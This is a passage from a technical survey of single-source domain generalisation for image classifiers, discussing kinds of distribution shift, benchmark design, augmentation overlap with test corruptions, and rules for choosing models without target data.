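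Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with shape and colour, half the images are red and half green in both the source and target A, so the diversity shift in colour is 0. Target A reverses the label that goes with each colour, so the sum over labels is 2 for each colour, and the correlation shift is $\frac{1}{2}(\frac{1}{2}\cdot 2+\frac{1}{2}\cdot 2)=1$. If a spurious feature with two equally common values matches the label 85% of the time in the source and 10% in the target, the correlation shift is 0.75. MNIST-M replaces MNIST's black backgrounds with patches of colour. If the two sets of backgrounds do not overlap, the diversity shift in background is 1 and the correlation shift is 0.

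Correlation shift differs from concept shift because the correct label of a complete image stays the same. A green 0 is still a 0, even if most green digits in the source domain were 1s.

To estimate diversity shift and correlation shift in real images, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell whether an image and its label come from the training or the test domain. They then estimate the density of each domain in the network's feature space. Most of the datasets they measured have mainly one kind of shift. Diversity shift dominates in PACS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and the hospital images of Camelyon17. Correlation shift dominates in Coloured MNIST, in an earlier version of NICO++ called NICO, and in a modified collection of celebrity portraits.

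Ye and colleagues also compared 15 training algorithms with ERM, training on several source domains. Most beat ERM on at most one of the two groups of datasets. A researcher who tests only on PACS and similar datasets could therefore miss a weakness that Coloured MNIST would expose.

The usual benchmarks for single-source domain generalisation contain little correlation shift, partly because of how their makers define domains. Each PACS domain has one style. If every source image is a photograph, style cannot help predict the label, so the source has no correlation between style and label that a target could reverse. The same holds for NICO++ when every source image shows grass. Narrower features, such as the texture of fur, can still correlate with the label, but nobody controls how those correlations change.

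*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that does reverse the correlations seen in training. Its pictures, made with an image generator, show four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In the easiest version, 97% of the bulldog images in one training domain and 87% in the other are set in the desert. In the test images, all the dogs in the desert are Labradors. A ResNet-18 trained with ERM labelled 72% of the test images correctly. In the hardest version, where groups of breeds are correlated with groups of backgrounds, it scored 47%, against 25% for random guessing. Spawrious is a multi-source benchmark because it has two training domains, but ERM ignores the domain labels.

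One single-source test comes from object detection, where a model has to locate objects as well as name them. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes training sets with an increasingly strong link between vehicle type and colour. As the link strengthened from 0.75 to 0.9, the detection score for trucks rose by 4.2% on test data with the same link but fell by 21% on the original, unbiased test data.

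Changes in the labelling rule are rarer still. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good benchmark for domain generalisation should have a large covariate shift and little concept shift. If a circle belongs to class A in training and class B in the test, no model can learn the new rule without information about the target. They propose to measure concept shift by applying the source's labelling rule to target images and the target's rule to source images. This measure is open to Chen and Xia's objection, because a labelling rule is undefined for images that its own domain cannot produce.

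Their argument justifies leaving out tests in which the right answer changes arbitrarily, but not tests with reversed backgrounds, since a bulldog in the snow is still a bulldog and a person can label it correctly.

### Which domain is the source

The choice of source can affect a score more than the choice of method. In experiments on SYNTHIA, Qiao and colleagues trained on motorway scenes in one condition at a time and tested on two towns, each in five conditions. The table gives the mean intersection over union, averaged over these ten targets.

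| Source | ERM | M-ADA |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway at dawn | 18.70 | 22.33 |
| Motorway in fog | 27.16 | 29.00 |
| Motorway in spring | 35.02 | 37.47 |

Changing the source from dawn to spring raised ERM's average by 16 points, while M-ADA's largest gain over ERM was less than four points. Scores also varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. ERM trained on the motorway at dawn scored 52.78 in the European town at dawn and 0.93 in the New York-like city at night.

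Researchers follow two conventions for PACS. Heidari and colleagues train only on photographs, while *PAPT++* (2026) and the prompt-tuning experiments of Xu and colleagues use each style as the source in turn and average the results. Averaging makes the result depend less on one source, but gives equal weight to tasks of very different practical interest, since few people have thousands of labelled sketches and no labelled photographs. The amount of training data also changes with the source, because PACS has 1,670 photographs and 3,929 sketches.

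### How far away the targets lie

CIFAR-10-C makes the effect of distance easy to see because each corruption comes in five levels of severity. When Qiao and colleagues trained on the clean photographs of CIFAR-10, M-ADA scored 90.5% and ERM 87.8% at the mildest level, compared with 65.6% and 56.1% at the most severe. An experimenter who reports only the most severe level will therefore report a gain more than three times as large as one who reports only the mildest.

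A method can also do well only on targets close to the source, as AugMix did on USPS. In Qiao and colleagues' digit experiments, d-SNE, which places images of the same class close together in feature space, scored 93.16% on USPS, 16 points above ERM, but did worse than ERM on the other three targets.

Measured distance does not always predict difficulty. Yu and colleagues measured how far several domains are from ImageNet using the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of a pretrained network's features. The distance was 128 for PACS art, 149 for cartoons and 210 for sketches. But for a ResNet-18 trained on PACS photographs with ERM, Efthymiadis and colleagues list accuracies of 64.1% on art, 23.6% on cartoons and 29.1% on sketches. Cartoons were harder than sketches despite being closer to ImageNet. The distances are only a rough guide here because they were measured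 from ImageNet, not from the PACS photographs.

When the target is very different from the source, the source may not contain enough information for the task. Lynch and colleagues mention doubts about whether a model can generalise from photographs to cartoons at all. People can, but they have seen many drawings before. The opposite problem is that domains may be too similar. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the domains within standard benchmarks cluster together, and suggests that the tests may be too easy for large models, possibly because of the models' pretraining data.

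### Targets that people can recognise

Benchmark makers usually remove images that people cannot recognise. The annotators of NICO++ rejected more than three quarters of the downloaded pictures. Lynch and colleagues captioned their generated images with a second model and discarded those whose captions lacked keywords such as "dog".

Such filtering is reasonable because a test needs correct labels, which people have to supply or check. It also ensures that at least one classifier, a human being, can succeed on both source and target. Dwork and colleagues showed that the existence of such a classifier is not enough for a learner with one source, but without it success on the target may be impossible.

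Filtering by recognisability probably favours methods that rely on shape. Efthymiadis and colleagues cite an experiment with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. People chose the label matching the shape 95.9% of the time. If people recognise objects mainly by shape, the images they accept will tend to preserve it. A method would need other features to handle a shift that destroyed outlines but left texture intact, as when a microscope image shows only a small piece of tissue. Results on cartoons and sketches are therefore weak evidence of how well a method would do on such a task.

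### Augmentations that resemble the test

Researchers often exclude a test corruption from their training augmentations so that it is new to the model. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution is not enough. They trained models on CIFAR-10 with various augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric augmentations helped considerably, but colour augmentations did not help. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each image, and shifted copies overlaid in this way look much like a blur.

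To measure such similarity, they describe a transformation $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it causes in a network's features. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then the distance from the average corruption to the closest of many sampled augmentations:

$$d = \min_{a}\,\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

The formula uses the closest augmentation rather than the average one because a few similar training examples are enough to keep the error low. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

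They then compared 512 augmentation schemes, built from all subsets of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and test error was above 0.6. Models trained with augmentations closer to a corruption thus tended to make fewer errors on it.

If an augmentation improves robustness because it resembles the test corruptions, its gains should shrink on dissimilar ones. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C while matching ImageNet-C's average difficulty for an ordinary model. The table shows the error of a ResNet-50 on both sets. AutoAugment uses a learned selection of standard operations, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches.

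| Error (%) | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian were almost equal on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept an eighth. AugMix still improved on ordinary training by five points. The new corruptions do not seem to be harder in general, because several robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error.

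The same kind of overlap occurs with artistic styles. Efthymiadis and colleagues added edge maps of the source photographs to an AlexNet's training data. Accuracy on PACS rose from 38.8% to 67.0% on sketches, from 37.3% to 48.2% on cartoons and from 54.3% to 58.5% on art. The gain was largest on sketches, which edge maps resemble most. When the network also used edge maps of the test images, its average gain on PACS was 15.6 points. On NICO++, where backgrounds change but all the images are photographs, the same approach raised accuracy by only 2.2 points, from a baseline of 23.8%. The NICO++ network was a ResNet-18 without pretraining, so the type of shift may not explain the whole difference.

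### PseudoDomainBed

Enomoto compared augmentations across several kinds of shift in a common framework. It builds on DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, created to compare multi-source algorithms under equal conditions. Enomoto's version, PseudoDomainBed, trains on one source and makes the other training domains by altering its images:

1. Draw a batch of labelled source images.
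2. Apply each chosen transformation to the whole batch, which gives one altered batch per transformation.
3. Treat each batch as a separate domain, and pass them all to a multi-source algorithm.
4. Update the network to reduce that algorithm's loss.

Three of the transformations imitate the styles in PACS. Style transfer produces art-like images, the CartoonGAN network produces cartoons, and edge detection produces sketches. The others are general augmentations. Among these, IPMix, which mixes images in ways meant to preserve the label, worked best. The main experiments used a pretrained ResNet-50 on PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, with three runs for each setting. Enomoto selected models by source validation and removed DomainBed's augmentation from the validation images.

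The ten baselines were ERM, which is ordinary training; seven augmentation methods (Mixup, CutMix, AugMix, IPMix, RandAugment, TrivialAugment and RandConv); SagNet, which is designed to reduce reliance on style; and RSC, which suppresses the features the network depends on most. The table shows IPMix, the strongest baseline, and ERM with different pseudo-domains.

| Accuracy (%) | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
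|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, source only | 60.6 | 56.3 | 53.4 | 32.2 | 50.6 |
| IPMix baseline | 64.6 | 65.9 | 55.6 | 34.9 | 55.2 |
| ERM with two IPMix domains | 64.6 | 63.4 | 55.1 | 36.6 | 54.9 |
| ERM with three style domains | 60.2 | 59.7 | 55.3 | 28.2 | 50.9 |
| ERM with all five | 64.9 | 69.9 | 55.4 | 31.1 | 55.3 |

With all five pseudo-domains, accuracy rose from 56.3% to 69.9% on PACS and fell from 32.2% to 31.1% on TerraIncognita. The standard errors on TerraIncognita are 0.7 and 0.6 points, so the fall could be chance. Adding the style domains to the two IPMix domains did clearer harm on TerraIncognita, lowering accuracy by 5.5 points while raising it by 6.5 on PACS. The average over the four datasets barely changed.

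A plausible explanation is that style transformations remove texture and colour, which the cartoons and sketches in PACS render differently from photographs. Every TerraIncognita image is a photograph, and fur may be the best way to identify an animal half hidden by a bush. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, showed the same contrast. The five pseudo-domains raised its accuracy on PACS from 73.7% to 79.6% but lowered its accuracy on TerraIncognita from 32.1% to 31.3%. Enomoto warns that researchers who evaluate only on PACS may develop methods that work only for changes of style.

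For each test domain, Enomoto left the matching transformation out of training: style transfer for art, CartoonGAN for cartoons, and edge detection for sketches. The gain on PACS therefore does not come simply from training on imitations of the test domain.

The rule still leaves some overlap. Cartoons have strong outlines, so images from CartoonGAN may prepare a network for sketches, just as shifted copies prepared Mintun and colleagues' models for blur. Enomoto also chose the three styles with PACS in mind. Because the training data change with the target, the scores on art, cartoons and sketches come from different models. A user who did not know the target could not apply the rule and would train one model with all the transformations.

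Enomoto also tried fourteen multi-source algorithms, and those that did better with real domains tended to do better with pseudo-domains. The SD algorithm, using two IPMix domains, had the best average with a ResNet-50, at 55.9%. The IPMix baseline reached 55.2%, so most of the improvement over ERM came from the choice of augmentation.

A further experiment compared pseudo-domains with real ones on equal amounts of data. The multi-source model trained on $n$ images, $n/3$ from each of three real domains. The single-source model trained on $n$ images from one domain, plus two IPMix versions of each. Both models used SD. As $n$ grew, accuracy rose steadily with real domains but not consistently with pseudo-domains. Accuracy with pseudo-domains also depended strongly on the source, and for some sources it exceeded the accuracy with real domains.

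Enomoto concludes that good pseudo-domains can sometimes replace real ones and that future research should focus on making them. The experiment supports the first claim only in hindsight, because the favourable sources were known only from their target scores. Someone with a single source usually cannot swap it for a better one. Enomoto also acknowledges that treating a weakly altered copy as a separate domain could do harm, because the copy may hardly differ from the source.

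The method's results on ImageNet were also mixed. Compared with IPMix alone, SD with two IPMix domains improved accuracy on six altered or newly collected versions of ImageNet by between 0.2 and 1.9 points. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on a seventh, which is one of two sets with artificial corruptions. Average accuracy over all seven rose by 0.3 points.

### From a few targets to others

Suppose a method beats ERM on all four digit targets. These targets weren't drawn at random from a population of possible targets, but even if they had been, independently, four wins would be weak evidence. A method that beat ERM on only 47% of the population would win four times out of four with probability $0.47^4$, or about 5%. Under the same assumption, nineteen wins on the 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C would be far stronger evidence, since a method would have to win on about 85% of the population to have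 the same chance. But those corruptions weren't drawn at random either, and they belong to four families, so a method that copes with one kind of noise will probably cope with another.

Similarity is a better basis for inference. Mintun and colleagues' experiments give reason to expect that a method that works on several kinds of blur will also work on a similar-looking one. By analogy, success on PACS sketches is some evidence about performance on DomainNet sketches. It is much weaker evidence about performance on a new trail camera, and Enomoto's results show that the same training change can improve performance on sketches and worsen it on new trail cameras. A conservation group should therefore give more weight to results on TerraIncognita than to an average over four benchmarks, and still more to how closely its own forest, cameras and species resemble those in the dataset.

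Success on these benchmarks is very little evidence of how a model will perform on targets that reverse a correlation in the source. A model can score well on sketches of dogs and still depend on backgrounds, because sketches often have no misleading background. Testing it on pictures of bulldogs in the snow would reveal that dependence, but someone would have to think of collecting them.

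## Choosing a model without target data

Every training method has hyperparameters, which are values the researcher chooses, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps and the weight of each term in the loss. Volpi's method, for example, has the penalty weight $\gamma$, which is meant to control how far altered images move from the source. In ordinary machine learning, a researcher trains a model with each of several values and keeps the one that does best on held-out data similar to the data it will be used on. In single-source domain generalisation, the researcher has no target data to make this choice with.

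How a model is chosen can affect accuracy on the target domains as much as the training method does. Efthymiadis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on PACS photographs and their edge maps, and tried 17 weights between 0 and 1 for the edge-map part of the loss. The weight that did best on held-out photographs gave 49.0% accuracy on art, cartoons and sketches, while the best weight for those targets gave 60.4%.

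Target accuracy also depends on when training stops. *PEER pressure* (2025) reports that when L2D was trained on PACS photographs, its accuracy on sketches fluctuated during training with a variance of 13.37, or a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points. If ten saved versions of the model varied independently and normally by that amount, the best would score about 5.6 points above their average. A researcher who used the sketch results to pick a version could report that gain without improving the method.

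A selection rule gives each candidate model $h$ in a pool $H$ a score $S(h)$ and keeps the candidate with the highest score, $\hat h$. If $A_T(h)$ is accuracy on the target, the cost of using the rule is its regret:

$$\max_{h \in H} A_T(h) - A_T(\hat h)$$

The score only needs to rank the best candidate first, even if its estimates of target accuracy are wrong. A rule that underestimated every candidate's target accuracy by 20 points would still select the best one, so it would have zero regret.

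### Source validation, leaving out a domain, and the oracle

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, and needs its own assumptions about the target. They therefore regard a domain generalisation method without a selection rule as incomplete. Their DomainBed framework, built for several sources, compares three rules:

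- **Source validation** keeps the model with the highest accuracy on unaltered held-out source examples. It assumes that the target resembles the source.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains on all the source domains except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each source. The hyperparameters with the highest average are then used to train on all the sources. This assumes that sources and targets are draws from one distribution over domains.
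- **Oracle selection** keeps the model with the highest accuracy on labelled target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods, but use it to estimate how much better selection could be. They allow each algorithm 20 looks at the target and no early stopping.

Leave-one-domain-out validation is impossible with one source, because holding out that source leaves no data for training. A researcher can instead hold out artificial domains made by altering the source data, but must then decide which alterations to use.

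DomainBed compared ERM with eight other algorithms on seven datasets. For each algorithm and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 sets of hyperparameters at random, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven datasets.

| Selection rule | ERM (%) | Best other algorithm (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 67.0 | 67.2 |
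| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Oracle selection | 68.9 | 69.4 |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than a point under any model-selection rule. With source validation, ERM also exceeded the best averages published earlier, for example with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and note that other methods might also improve with these changes. A new method's lead over a poorly tuned ERM baseline may therefore come from tuning.

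The benefit of oracle selection varied widely between datasets. It raised ERM's accuracy by 6.5 points on Coloured MNIST and 5.5 on TerraIncognita, but by at most 1.4 on each of the other five. It raised IRM's accuracy on Coloured MNIST by 18 points, from 51.8% to 70.2%. Training had produced much better models than the ones source validation selected. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) suggests that this happens because the validation data contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so models that ignore those correlations score lower in source validation.

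The same problem occurs outside image recognition. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares source validation with oracle selection for choosing among saved versions of models that infer what a person is doing from phone sensors. In one multi-source comparison, source validation recovered about 53% of the gain available to oracle selection in one test setting and 26% in another. One network finished 1.03 points below ERM with source validation and 2.80 points above it with oracle selection. Some of the missing gain may be unattainable for any rule that doesn't use the test data, because oracle selection also benefits from chance peaks in test accuracy.

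### Validating on altered source images

Efthymiadis and colleagues developed augmented validation for the single-source case. They took 76 augmentations from a public software library, which sorts them into ten groups: arithmetic, artistic, blur, colour, contrast, convolutional, edges, geometric, segmentation and weather. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside part of the source data for validation.
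2. For each image, draw one augmentation at random from each group and apply each separately, which gives ten altered copies.
3. Save these copies, so that every candidate faces the same test.
4. Keep the candidate that labels the most copies correctly.

With $m$ validation images, and $a_{ig}$ for the augmentation drawn from group $g$ for image $i$, the score is

$$S(h) = \frac{1}{10m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{g=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}\{h(a_{ig}(x_i)) = y_i\}$$

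Efthymiadis and colleagues first used the score to compare six methods: four published ones, ERM and their own. Source validation had a weak negative correlation with test accuracy and ranked most of the methods below ERM, while augmented validation had a strong positive correlation. Choosing by augmented validation instead of source validation raised test accuracy by 22.2 points on PACS and 7.3 on Mini-DomainNet, a 126-class subset of DomainNet. With only six methods, it is less certain that source validation correlates negatively with test accuracy than that it fails to identify the good methods.

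Source validation works poorly on PACS partly because the task is too easy. The validation set contains about 167 photographs, so one photograph changes the accuracy by 0.6 points, and good models make almost no mistakes on it. When Efthymiadis and colleagues used a vision transformer, seven variants of their method tied for first. Altering the images makes the test harder and separates the candidates. A version with only one altered copy per photograph still worked much better than source validation, so the larger number of images is not the main reason for the improvement.

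A larger experiment used more than 4,500 trained models. Each rule selected a learning rate and a variant of the paper's own method. The variants differ in whether they use edge maps and extra augmentations. The table gives the test accuracy of the model each rule selected.

| Test accuracy (%) | Source validation | Augmented validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, vision transformer | 68.70 | 74.48 | 75.68 |
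| PACS, ResNet-18 | 51.75 | 65.85 | 66.19 |
| Mini-DomainNet, ResNet-18 | 52.98 | 57.35 | 57.89 |
| Mini-DomainNet, AlexNet | 39.82 | 48.85 | 49.10 |
| NICO++, ResNet-18 | 26.86 | 29.12 | 29.12 |
| Digits, LeNet | 72.51 | 82.61 | 83.83 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-50 | 78.73 | 93.56 | 94.47 |

Augmented validation gained 8.6 points on average and recovered more than four fifths of the gap to the oracle in every row. But the seven rows are not independent successes, because in five of them it selected the same variant, trained with both edge maps and extra augmentations. In those five, always using that variant without any validation would have done about as well once the learning rate was set.

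The gains were smaller when the method was fixed and only one hyperparameter varied. Across 21 combinations of dataset, network and test procedure, augmented validation improved on source validation by an average of 0.7 points for the learning rate and 3.4 points for the weight of the edge-map loss. For the learning rate, augmented validation did worse in six of the 21 combinations. For the edge-map weight, two thirds of the gain came from PACS with a ResNet-18, and the average gain over the other combinations was 1.3 points. Efthymiadis and colleagues expected this difference. A bad learning rate also lowers accuracy on ordinary source images, so source validation can detect it.

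### Keeping training and validation augmentations apart

A model trained on blurred images will do well on blurred validation images, whether or not it can handle anything else. When Efthymiadis and colleagues used the same augmentations for training and validation, the validation score overestimated the performance of models trained with them. It did the same for ACVC, a published method, probably because ACVC's training uses some of the same augmentations.

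They address this with a two-fold split, training each candidate with five groups of augmentations and validating it on the other five, then swapping the halves and averaging the two scores. This roughly doubles the computation needed for selection. After choosing the hyperparameters, they train the final model with all ten groups. The score therefore comes from two models that were each trained with half the augmentations, and no unused augmentations remain for testing the final model.

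Augmentations in separate groups can still alter images in similar ways. Mintun and colleagues found that training on overlaid, shifted copies of an image also prepares a network for motion blur. If geometric augmentations are used for training and blurs for validation, a similar overlap could raise the validation score even though no augmentation appears in both halves. Dividing the augmentations by their measured distance in a network's feature space would address this more directly than dividing them by name.

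### Whether the augmentations cover the coming shift

Efthymiadis and colleagues justify the long list of augmentations by arguing that it covers a broad range of the shifts a model might encounter. The method strictly requires only the weaker condition that the candidates that do best on the altered images also do best on the target. For example, the validation images need not include fog if the models that perform well on blurred and low-contrast images also perform well on foggy ones.

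In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared models on artificially corrupted images and on photographs affected by real weather and lighting. Average performance on the two was strongly correlated. This gives some support, from outside the usual benchmarks, for validating on a mixture of alterations, at least for changes in weather and lighting.

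The choice of alterations still matters. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of synthetic corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts much better than others. It also cites conflicting earlier results, in which robustness to synthetic blur predicted robustness to real blur well, but robustness to commonly used corruptions did not correlate with robustness to natural shifts. Adding more alterations therefore does not necessarily improve validation. Augmented validation gives each of its ten groups equal weight, so if the target differs from the source only in blur, nine tenths of the score comes from other alterations.

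The results of Efthymiadis and colleagues are most convincing for changes of style. Their list of augmentations includes artistic effects and edge detection, which plausibly resemble the cartoons and sketches in PACS. NICO++, where the surroundings change instead of the style, is a harder test. Augmented validation selected the same model as the oracle there, but from only three variants of the method. When used to choose only the learning rate, it did 0.1 or 0.2 points worse than source validation for all three test procedures.

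The 76 augmentations do not cover every shift, and none is designed, for example, to move a Spawrious bulldog from the desert to the snow. A model that identifies bulldogs by the desert can still do so when the image is blurred or rotated, so its score may stay high. Colour augmentations also lower the score of a model that relies on colour, even in tasks where colour is informative, such as sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Augmented validation, like training on augmented images, therefore depends on knowledge of the task.

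### What a look at the target is worth

Yu and colleagues measured the advantage of oracle selection over source validation on DomainNet and NICO++. They split each dataset's six domains into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. They then used oracle selection to choose hyperparameters for one, two or three target domains at a time. When they chose for more than one, they had to use the same model for all of them. The table gives the advantage of oracle selection in percentage points, averaged over the three targets.

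| Targets | One target per model | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The direction of the change follows from arithmetic. For $K$ targets,

$$\max_h \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_k(h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_h A_k(h)$$

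The best average that a single model can reach across the targets equals the average when each target has its own best model only if one model is best on every target. Otherwise it is worse. In the experiment, the advantage shrank by 35% to 79% with three targets. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each trained model on several domains.

Most single-source experiments already do this, but it protects the results only if the researcher uses the same model for every target. Choosing a different version for each target restores the full advantage.

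Using target data to choose a model can improve results by much more than a point. In the experiments of Efthymiadis and colleagues, the oracle beat source validation by 2 to 16 points, even though it chose a single model for all the targets. Their candidates included different ways of using edge maps and augmentations, so they differed far more than models that vary only in hyperparameters. The size of the gain depends on how varied the candidates are and how badly a rule that doesn't use target data ranks them.

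Oracle selection can also happen before the recorded search begins. Yu and colleagues point out that a researcher can use target results to narrow the range of hyperparameters and then choose within that range by source validation. The final step looks correct, but the target results have already influenced the outcome.

### A frozen rule on new datasets

In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) asked whether real differences between source domains help to choose hyperparameters for a new domain. Zaveri distinguished between using target data to pick a model and using target results to design the selection rule. A rule that picks models using only source data may still have been designed using target results on the same benchmark. To avoid this, Zaveri developed a rule on VLCS and OfficeHome, froze it, and tested it on TerraIncognita and SVIRO, a set of synthetic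 images of the rear seats of ten car models.

Each of the 14 new targets had 64 candidate sets of hyperparameters. The frozen rule first keeps the 16 with the highest source validation accuracy, measured on the pooled sources. For each of these it trains models with one source domain left out, measures accuracy on the missing domain, and calculates

$$R = \text{mean accuracy} - \text{standard deviation across the left-out domains}$$

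The rule selects the candidate with the highest $R$, averaged over three training runs. Suppose one candidate scores 80% on each of three left-out domains and another scores 90%, 85% and 71%. The second has the higher mean, 82 against 80, but its standard deviation of about 8 lowers its $R$ to 74. The first has a standard deviation of zero, so its $R$ is 80 and the rule selects it.

This rule raised balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, by 0.444 points over source validation on TerraIncognita and lowered it by 0.251 points on SVIRO. Weighting the two datasets equally gives an average change of +0.097 points (95% interval -0.685 to +0.960). Weighting each target equally would give about -0.05 points, so the sign of the average depends on the weighting. The rule did better than source validation on five targets and worse on nine, with changes ranging from a gain of 2.7 points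 at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points in one car model.

For all 14 targets, the rule selected a candidate with a higher $R$ than source validation did, but that candidate was more accurate on the target in only five cases. Consistency across the known domains was a poor guide to accuracy on the target.

A researcher with one source has less information than Zaveri's rule, which could use each candidate's accuracy on real domains held out from training. Augmented validation has to replace those domains with artificial ones. If accuracy on real held-out domains does not reliably improve the choice of model, resemblance to deployment is not enough reason to trust artificial domains either. Augmented validation has to be shown to improve target accuracy, preferably on datasets that played no part in designing the rule. Efthymiadis and colleagues did not freeze their rule and test it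 on new datasets, although using a whole software library left them less room to tailor it.

The interval for this comparison includes a gain of nearly a point, so the study does not show that the two rules are equivalent. Leaving out a source also means training on fewer domains than the final model will have, which augmented validation avoids. Zaveri used only one pretrained ResNet-18 and trained only its last block and classifier, for 200 updates.

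The baseline was also stronger than source validation is with one source, because validating on data pooled from several domains already favours models that work across them. Zaveri measured target accuracy for every candidate on the two development datasets. There, the baseline's average rank correlation with target accuracy was 0.81 on VLCS and 0.94 on OfficeHome, and its average regret was 0.94 points, which left little room for improvement. In the single-source experiments on PACS with a ResNet-18, source validation fell more than 14 points short of the oracle.

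The two studies also compared different kinds of candidates. Zaveri's differed in learning rate, dropout and similar settings, while augmented validation gained most when choosing between methods. When choosing only the learning rate, augmented validation gained 0.7 points on average, which is within Zaveri's interval. Both studies are compatible with the view that source validation is often adequate for ordinary hyperparameters, but not for deciding whether to use edge maps or heavy augmentation with a single source.

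### The objection to repeated testing

A stricter objection applies even to researchers who never tune on the target. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) argue that benchmarking domain generalisation is contradictory. Once researchers use accuracy on a domain to choose between methods, that domain has influenced development and is no longer unseen. By this standard, researchers use the target domain when they choose a method for its published SVHN score, or when they look through the target images before setting a hyperparameter.

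Their example is the paper that introduced RSC, the feature-suppressing method among Enomoto's baselines. The paper compared several ways of choosing which features to suppress by their accuracy on the PACS targets. Average accuracy was 79.94% without suppression, 81.05% with random suppression and 82.91% with the best strategy, which became part of the method. In a later comparison listed by Yu and colleagues, which used DomainBed's protocol and a larger network, RSC scored 85.2% on PACS and ERM scored 85.5%. We would expect RSC's advantage to disappear if part of the original gain was specific to those tests, but the larger network and better-tuned baseline may also explain it, so the result does not prove that RSC had been fitted to PACS.

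Mucsányi and colleagues treat the contradiction as unavoidable because researchers have to monitor progress somehow. That is reasonable, since without a test nobody could discover that a method fails. The amount of information taken from the target also matters. Choosing the best of 20 models by their target accuracy reveals at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits about the target data, whereas training on thousands of target labels can reveal far more. But small amounts add up when many researchers use the same targets for years, as they have with the four digit collections since 2018.

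Several measures slow this down. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest using the test set about once per paper, replacing benchmarks periodically, and adding random noise to reported accuracies. A hidden test server could also publish only the ranking of methods. However, new benchmarks make results harder to compare with old ones, and noise can hide small improvements. Even if each paper uses the test set only once, total use still grows with the number of papers.

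Zaveri's later analyses illustrate how little one can confirm with a reused benchmark. After the frozen test, Zaveri compared nine domain-aware rules, including the frozen one, on all four datasets. Two beat source validation on average, by at most 0.086 points. Zaveri then chose a rule using three datasets at a time and scored it on the fourth. The average result was 0.425 points worse than source validation, and Zaveri kept source validation instead of proposing another rule to test.

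## Pretraining and whether the targets are unseen

A model can also gain information about a target before source training begins, through its pretrained backbone. A ResNet-18 trained on the 1,670 photographs in PACS usually starts with weights fitted to 1.28 million ImageNet images. It is therefore unclear how many domains the model has learned from and whether the targets were among them.

### The case for using only photographs as the source

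Efthymiadis and colleagues argue that a network pretrained on ImageNet may use only photographs as its source domain. ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs, so a network later trained on PACS photographs has still seen only one style. If it is trained on sketches instead, it has seen two styles, and photographs are among its supposedly unseen targets. The restriction does not apply to networks that start from random weights, such as the one they used for NICO++.

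Many papers do not follow this rule. Xu and colleagues' prompt-tuning experiments used an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 and took each PACS style as the source in turn. ERM averaged 66.4% when trained on cartoons, 58.6% on art, 34.0% on photographs and 27.5% on sketches. Under the photograph-only rule, only the 34.0% counts as a single-source result, but papers usually report the average of all four, which here is 46.6%. Pretraining on photographs does not guarantee success, since the network trained on sketches did worst even though photographs were one of its targets.

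The rule treats all photographs as one domain. That suits PACS, whose domains are styles, but not TerraIncognita or VLCS, whose domains all consist of photographs. ImageNet may contain pictures much like those in any of these domains, so restricting the source to photographs does not make the targets unseen.

### Training the last layer or the whole network

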